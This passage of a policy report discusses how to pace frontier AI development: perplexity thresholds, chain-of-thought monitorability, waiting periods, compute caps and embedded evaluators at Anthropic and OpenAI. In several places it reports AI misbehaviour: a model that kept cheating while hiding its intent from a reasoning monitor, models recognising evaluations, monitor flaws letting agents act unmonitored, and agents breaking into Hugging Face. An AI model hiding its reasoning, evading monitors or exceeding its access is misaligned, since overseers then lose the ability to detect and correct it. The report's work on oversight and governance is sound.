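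| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki could not predict |

These differences look small. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a score of 0.76, and would reach about 50% in the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than training compute because it also reflects better algorithms. He thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to improve fast enough to keep up. A perplexity limit would apply whether people or AI systems made the advances, so nobody would need to work out how much of the research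 AI had done.

But thezvi questioned whether lower perplexity had caused the jump in mathematics, since the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. He also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki agrees that the abilities were hard to foresee. This makes any particular limit difficult to justify, because nobody can say that a model is safe at 0.70 and dangerous at 0.69. There is therefore a stronger case for using perplexity to decide when a model needs thorough new tests than for using it to measure how dangerous the model is.

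### Why scores from different companies do not compare

Each developer's software divides text into tokens in its own way, which changes the score even when two models predict the text equally well. Suppose each of two models has a total loss of 500 nats on the same text. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.) Both models have given the whole text the same probability, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

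- With 250 tokens, the average loss is 500/250 = 2, and the perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4.
- With 200 tokens, the average loss is 500/200 = 2.5, and the perplexity is e^2.5 ≈ 12.2.

The second model looks much worse only because its tokens are longer. Companies normally want good scores, but if a capability limit required a company to stop development when its model's perplexity fell too low, the company could use longer tokens to make the model look weaker.

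Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = total loss in nats/(ln 2 × number of bytes).

A byte is the computer storage needed for one ordinary English letter. If the example text is 1,000 bytes long, both models score 500/(0.693 × 1,000), or about 0.72 bits per byte.

Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's because the models use the same tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. He thought comparisons between laboratories would need different test texts and might require bits per byte, according to thezvi.

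The choice of text matters because a model best predicts the text that most resembles its training data. OpenAI's scores come from a snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A fair test would need many kinds of text, because a company that trained mainly on biology papers might score badly on code and still have a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses.

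Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures without its code. If OpenAI published the code, other companies could train on it, intentionally or not, which would make their scores unreliable. An independent organisation could avoid this by collecting newly written text, keeping it secret and running every company's models on it, including older models for comparison.

That would require cooperation from companies that have published no scores. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but thezvi complained that it had not named a concrete alternative. He also acknowledged that securities law might make it risky for Anthropic to publish such figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

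Even perfectly comparable perplexity scores would miss improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledged that a model becomes far more capable when it writes out its reasoning, although its perplexity doesn't fall. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model could do far more. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as almost equal. A developer that had reached the limit could also keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning or by giving it more time to reason.

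The lowest possible score is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 is half of the possible improvement if the minimum is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so developers would need to set successive limits closer together without knowing exactly how close.

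Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can become very good at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

### Monitorability as the first condition

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman expects this monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today.

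Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a suitable milestone. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that he had not specified what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it.

A practical test could measure how often a monitor catches bad behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks and get it to sabotage 100 of them. The monitor catches 95 acts of sabotage and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 honest tasks. In real use, sabotage might occur in only one task in 10,000. A million tasks would then include 100 acts of sabotage, and at the same rates the monitor would catch about 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A standard that counted only the sabotage caught would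 leave out the work of checking those false alarms.

Developers could also make a monitor less reliable by training models to satisfy it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing its intentions but continued to cheat. A shared standard would therefore have to restrict how developers train their models, as well as set a score for the monitor.

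In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said that common standards must suit different technical approaches and that interpreting them would require some judgement. Requiring every developer to use chain-of-thought monitoring would not suit every approach, since some future models may not write out their reasoning. Requiring a certain detection rate would be fairer, but someone would still have to judge whether the staged sabotage resembled what a model might really do. This is one reason the choice of evaluator matters.

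Monitorability is a sensible first condition because it makes other evidence more credible. A model's good behaviour in a test is much more reassuring if people can tell why it behaved well. But later thresholds would also need evidence that developers could stop any bad behaviour they detected.

### Where capability tests fail

A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer show how much they differ in ability. If one model breaks into 98 of 100 practice networks and its successor breaks into 99, the successor may be slightly better or vastly better. Pachocki wrote that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Saturation especially undermines arguments from inability. A developer can argue that a model is harmless because it fails easy tests, but once the model passes them all, the developer needs harder tests or a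 different argument.

A model that fails every attempt at a task may still have some ability to do it. If it fails 100 independent attempts at an attack, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% rate, agents that made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times. Better tools or instructions could raise the rate after the test.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, or hide what they can do. Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is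 weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Pachocki expects models to recognise both tests and training more often as they get better at predicting text. If he is right, capability tests will become less reliable as developers approach the thresholds, which is when the tests matter most.

Companies can also change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company said it would deal with those risks in other ways, and the change alone does not show that a model was about to reach the old threshold. Anthropic made a more awkwardly timed change on 14 May 2025, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to cover some sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced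 its first model released under ASL-3 protections.

Some thresholds will need revision, because a threshold written before anyone has seen a capability may be too high or too low. A shared agreement could let any company tighten its own rules immediately but require the consent of the other companies or a regulator to loosen them. It could also apply looser rules only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that no company could change a threshold to let its latest model through.

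## Speed limits on AI systems that build AI systems

A capability threshold protects people only if a developer has time to test a model before that model starts helping to build the next one. AI systems that speed up research shorten that time. Speed limits restrict the rate of progress directly, which they can do by delaying the use of new models in research, capping the computing power behind them or reserving certain decisions for people.

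### The feedback loop

Researchers at a frontier developer use their newest model to write software, run experiments and analyse the results. If it does this better than its predecessor, they finish the next model sooner, and that model then speeds up their work again.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce a model, and each new model makes research 25% faster. The second model takes 96 days, the third about 77 and the tenth only 16. But improvements may become harder to find, and a training run needs time on the chips however good the researchers are. If each model also requires 25% more work than the last, every model still takes 120 days.

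The best evidence on how strong the loop is comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. thezvi quoted the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

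METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that share is right, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old rate.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at tasks that take up half of a project's time and no faster at the rest, the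 project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, among other problems.

The benchmark result is better evidence, but the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi acknowledged that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. This may be why Epoch AI's independent measure showed no recent acceleration as of August.

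Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave governments relying on one evaluator's judgement of one company. There is even less evidence about other developers. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, but the remarks Freedom Bunker quoted included no comparable measurements.

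METR did not find full recursive self-improvement at Anthropic. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that date rests on only a year of data from one company. Still, even at the low end of METR's range, safety staff have about a quarter less time to prepare for each advance than before.

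### Waiting periods

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier, but safety work is exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company may lengthen the wait over time, and Amodei said that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. People can use the time to study the model before it helps build another.

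An agency could substantially lengthen the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary. Exceptions to the wait would probably cover security work as well as alignment and safety. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

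The effect depends on what researchers do during the wait. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and depends wholly on the last, so that no work can begin until the wait is over. Waits of 14, 60 and 90 days would then cut the number of generations per year by about 10%, 33% and 43%.

In practice, researchers would keep working with an older model during a 60-day wait. If they work at 80% of the speed the new model would allow, they get 48 days' worth of work done and lose only 12 days.

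| Wait | Days per generation if work stops | Fall in generations per year | Days per generation if work continues at 80% speed | Fall in generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | None | 120 | None |
| 14 days | 134 | 10% | 123 | 2% |
| 60 days | 180 | 33% | 132 | 9% |
| 90 days | 210 | 43% | 138 | 13% |

The waiting rule slows progress more when the new model is a much better researcher than the old one, and less when it adds little. If researchers using the old model work at only half the speed they would with the new one, a 90-day wait cuts the number of model generations by 27% instead of 13%.

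Companies also develop several models at once. The Indian Express reported that METR learned Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. With models that close together, the next could be ready before the 60-day wait for the previous one ended. The law would then do little to reduce how often models appear. But it would slow the feedback from each model to later ones, because the models researchers use as tools would always be at least 60 days old.

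A developer that wanted to avoid the wait would have several ways to do it:

- **Small steps.** If a law covered only large improvements, a company could make five updates of 5% each and end up with a model 28% better. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait.
- **Unfinished models.** If the clock starts when training ends, researchers could use an intermediate version while training continues, unless the law covers those versions too.
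- **Copying.** A company could train an older model on the new one's outputs and use the improved older model straight away.
- **The safety exemption.** A new model could repair faults in the company's training software as a security task, and the repairs might also make the next training run faster.

An evaluator would need records of which model did which work to catch any of these. A calendar alone is not enough.

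### Caps on training compute

Governments could instead cap the number of computing operations that a developer may use to train one model. The data centre's operator can estimate this number from how many chips were used, their average speed and how long they ran. For example, 100,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A regulator could compare the developer's report with the data centre's records without seeing the model.

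An obvious way around the cap is to split training into smaller runs. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a company could use 9 × 10²⁶ on pretraining, then use the same amount on reinforcement learning and call it a separate project. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to all the compute used to train a model, including the compute used to train any other model whose outputs it learned from.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they achieve more with the same compute. A compute cap would need to fall every year to hold capability steady, and nobody can measure exactly how far it would need to fall.

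AI research assistants make this problem worse because part of their work is finding better algorithms. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that a compute cap would miss much of the feedback loop. A cap would still slow overall progress, since larger training runs produce better models, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to use AI to improve algorithms. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Hot Air.

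### Limits on compute for research

Before a developer trains a full-sized model, its researchers use many chips to test ideas on smaller models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting this work as well. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would then limit the share used to make models more capable.

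In Larsen and Dean's example, research on capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The company can therefore keep using its chips and earning money from them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in capability driven by AI research) by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up more durable controls.

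Dean and Larsen count GPU-hours, meaning one AI chip running for one hour. In the fuller version on their website, they describe a database in which the company records each job's chip-hours with details such as the chip type, user and model. An auditor could sample the entries and check them against the chips' activity. METR had access to some comparable information at Anthropic, including training compute in many areas and spending on AI agents, so a company can show such records to an outsider without publishing them.

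The main weakness is that researchers could relabel capabilities work. They could describe a reinforcement learning experiment as alignment work, and it might be both, as reinforcement learning from human feedback was. Dean and Larsen propose a way to separate capabilities research from the rest, but they argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported being at the 15% cap might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than allowed.

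A limit on the share of computing power used for capabilities research also loosens as the company grows. If a developer's total computing power quadrupled, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as the 64% it used for capabilities research in the example. Lawmakers could avoid this by capping the number of chip-hours, or by lowering the permitted share as companies add chips. But a limit on the share has an advantage over a cap on training runs, because it covers the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

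### Decisions that people must make

The law could also reserve some decisions for people, such as starting a large training run, choosing which experiments to pursue or changing the software that monitors a model. Inspectors would count the decisions a named person approved and the changes that went ahead without approval. Anthropic already has a version of this rule. Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, according to Freedom Bunker.

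A law could require people to judge which experiments are worth trying, while letting AI continue to write most of the code. This would keep people informed about where research was heading. Fist and Khan call this judgement "research taste" and divide the skills behind AI research into taste and software engineering. They find the evidence of AI progress less clear for taste than for software engineering.

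Company records would show who approved a change, but not whether that person understood it. Suppose AI agents propose 2,000 changes a day and ten reviewers work eight hours each. Each reviewer can spend an average of 2.4 minutes on a change, which could lead them to approve changes without examining them. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the ten can handle only 240 changes a day, so requiring one for every change would limit the speed of development. A company could evade this limit by bundling hundreds of changes into one request, or by letting people approve a summary that the AI wrote. Inspectors could test whether reviews are thorough by submitting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject.

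### Who would gain from a speed limit

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for developers with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air carried the complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic contradicted this, because it defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 1% of the compute used to train today's leading models and a tenth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws.

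If the complaint is accurate, such a definition could burden companies far behind the frontier. The wait itself is less likely to protect the leader, because a rule like Anthropic's own, which covers models that advance the frontier, would make the leading company wait while a company that was only catching up could continue. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of entrenchment by keeping the threshold for a frontier model high and updating it.

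Other critics expect countries that do not comply to take the lead. Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and Chinese researchers are interested in the same technology. Hot Air noted that in September, 33 researchers from institutions including ByteDance and Tsinghua University posted a five-stage road map towards AI that improves the methods used to build its successors. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also warns about this trend, but the country's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering".

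Amodei's answer is to slow China down by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and strengthening protection against the theft of weights and against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). thezvi agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

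The table shows roughly how much time a waiting period would take from American companies. With a 60-day wait, they would lose about a month a year if they continued work with older models, and about four months a year if all work stopped. A six-month lead would last more than five years in the first case but only a year and a half in the second. These figures apply only if Chinese developers progress as fast as American companies would without the wait. A developer with its own feedback loop and no waiting period could catch up much sooner. A shared limit would avoid that problem, but each side would need a way to detect large training runs in the other's territory.

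Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. A fixed wait limits their discretion, because anyone can check whether 60 days have passed. But officials would still decide which models were significantly more capable, what counted as safety work and how long an extension should last. A law could require them to publish their reasons, and could make each extension expire unless they renewed it. Removing all their discretion would be a mistake, because 60 days could be ample for one model and far too short for another.

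Some critics think the proposed waits are too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, called them "too fast" and said the plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The figures above support him on the initial waiting period, though an agency could extend it. If every generation brings the same improvement, a 60-day wait during which older models keep working would reduce a pace of 1.9 times the historical rate only to about 1.7. A 90-day wait during which all work stopped would reduce it to about 1.1.

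## Evaluators inside companies and independent audits

A rival or a regulator can rely on a 60-day waiting period only if someone outside the company can check which model did which work, and when. Outsiders can find out from evaluators who work inside the company, auditors who visit periodically, mandatory incident reports and employees who speak up.

### What an embedded evaluator does

An embedded evaluator works at the developer's offices, usually on the developer's computers, and can examine training as well as finished models. In September Amodei gave these evaluators three tasks: verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes.

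A check on a waiting period might go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluators' employer agree on who will do the work, what they may examine and what they may publish. The developer screens the candidates for security risks and conflicts of interest.
2. The evaluators get accounts that let them read training records, talk to staff and test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.
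3. They compare the records of what AI agents did with the date on which each model finished training, and they ask engineers about any job the records do not explain.
4. They send a draft report to the developer, which can ask them to remove trade secrets, and publish the rest.
5. If they find a violation, they take it to executives or the board, and later check whether the company has dealt with it.

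Nobody can read all the records of a large training run. If a model misbehaves in one transcript out of every 10,000, evaluators who read 1,000 at random have about a 10% chance of seeing a case. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. In practice, they rely on the company's own monitors to flag suspicious transcripts and on AI agents to search the rest. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did this when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), investigator Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

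Evaluators can narrow their work by testing particular claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. One such claim is that no model has tried to work against the company during internal use. A small team could disprove this claim by finding one clear attempt, but would struggle to prove it.

### Anthropic's evaluators

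Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear that they would carry trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and by 8 October its position in some of the talks seemed to have softened.

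On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted information.

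Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

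Sam McCandlish said that work on METR's November report, which covers how fast Anthropic is improving its models, began well before this programme and was separate from it (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The report is good evidence that outsiders with internal data can learn things the public could not, but it does not test whether permanent evaluators can hold a company to a promise.

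### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new flaws, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

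On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The table compares the terms of four arrangements at the two companies.

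| Evaluator | Developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of the company's risk teams | No approval needed; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training data | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
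| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Transluce controls the report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message each other. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This restriction is serious because an employee with bad news may be unwilling to share it if OpenAI is involved.

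OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment.

### Who pays and who can end the work

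Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

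Refusing payment removes only one source of pressure on evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Because these agreements are voluntary, a company can drop an unwelcome evaluator by not offering it another agreement. OpenAI could do this soon, since Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months.

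### Bank examiners

Anthropic and Amodei point to bank supervision as a precedent. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve have long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. Banks pay for the OCC through compulsory fees but cannot choose their examiners or send them away.

Close supervision seems to make banks safer. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied banks that received extra attention because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district. These banks held less risky loans than similar banks elsewhere, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. The study measured supervisory attention as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from having examiners on site.

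On-site examiners can still miss serious problems at the company they monitor. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the OCC had failed to follow up on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

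Examiners can also come to see things as the bank does. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and depended on their goodwill for information. One employee told him that capture set in within three weeks on the job. American law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and the OCC regularly rotates the head of each large-bank team. OpenAI has also included cooling-off periods in its rules for assessors.

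### Nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at American nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its rules are a stricter version of what Amodei proposes. A plant must give resident inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". It must also give them a rent-free office, and its staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. An inspector can stay at one plant for up to seven years.

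No American commercial reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This is only weak evidence that resident inspection prevents meltdowns, because the industry also changed its training, equipment and emergency procedures after the accident.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how resident inspectors can fail. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors had known that rust and boric acid were clogging air filters, but nobody had traced the cause. NRC staff in Washington had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of 2001, then let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. Rotating the inspectors would not have prevented it,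 because the pressure to limit costs was on their superiors.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to that of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector, but unlike the inspector's, it depends on the company's consent.

### Periodic audits and the laws that call for them

A periodic auditor arrives after the event, compares a company's records or claims with a standard, gives an opinion and leaves. METR did this kind of work when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Because periodic auditors do not stay, they have less opportunity to befriend the staff and can audit several companies. But if a developer uses a new model too early in March, an auditor who comes in December will learn of it only from records the developer has kept.

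Unlike the embedded programmes, a legal duty to undergo an audit, such as the one Illinois lawmakers wrote into SB 315, does not depend on a company's goodwill. Its usefulness depends on who picks the auditor and whether the auditor tests the models or only reads the company's paperwork. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit of large developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

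Two later California bills took different approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Private certifiers would have competed for developers' business, and the most lenient might have attracted the most. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency. This would make it harder for an auditor to hide a bad record, but would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

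### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports can reveal dangers that evaluators and auditors didn't think to check for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

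The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that category would not have covered it. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A rule for pacing would also need to cover near misses. Aviation has covered them since 1976 through a reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

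A report is also only the start of an inquiry. METR and Redwood originally had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They ended up with six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. Before that investigation, METR had set out what outsiders should ask after such incidents and what access they might need. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents at OpenAI when he sued the company in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Nobody can tell from that number whether OpenAI is more careless than its rivals unless they all count incidents the same way.

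Employees often learn of risks at AI companies before outsiders do. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much dangerous AI work was legal.

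SB 53 deals with part of this problem by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify, and neither may an evaluator who works for a separate organisation.

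### Are the evaluators independent?

Hot Air argued that the AI safety field is so close to Dario Amodei, through money, friendship and marriage, that outside auditors would be his associates. Its language was polemical, but some of the ties are real. Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. While Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the organisation from which METR later separated.

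METR's work does not suggest that the group protects Anthropic. METR criticised the staff survey in the company's February risk report, and two weeks before the stock-market listing it published its finding that Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic's own conditions bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

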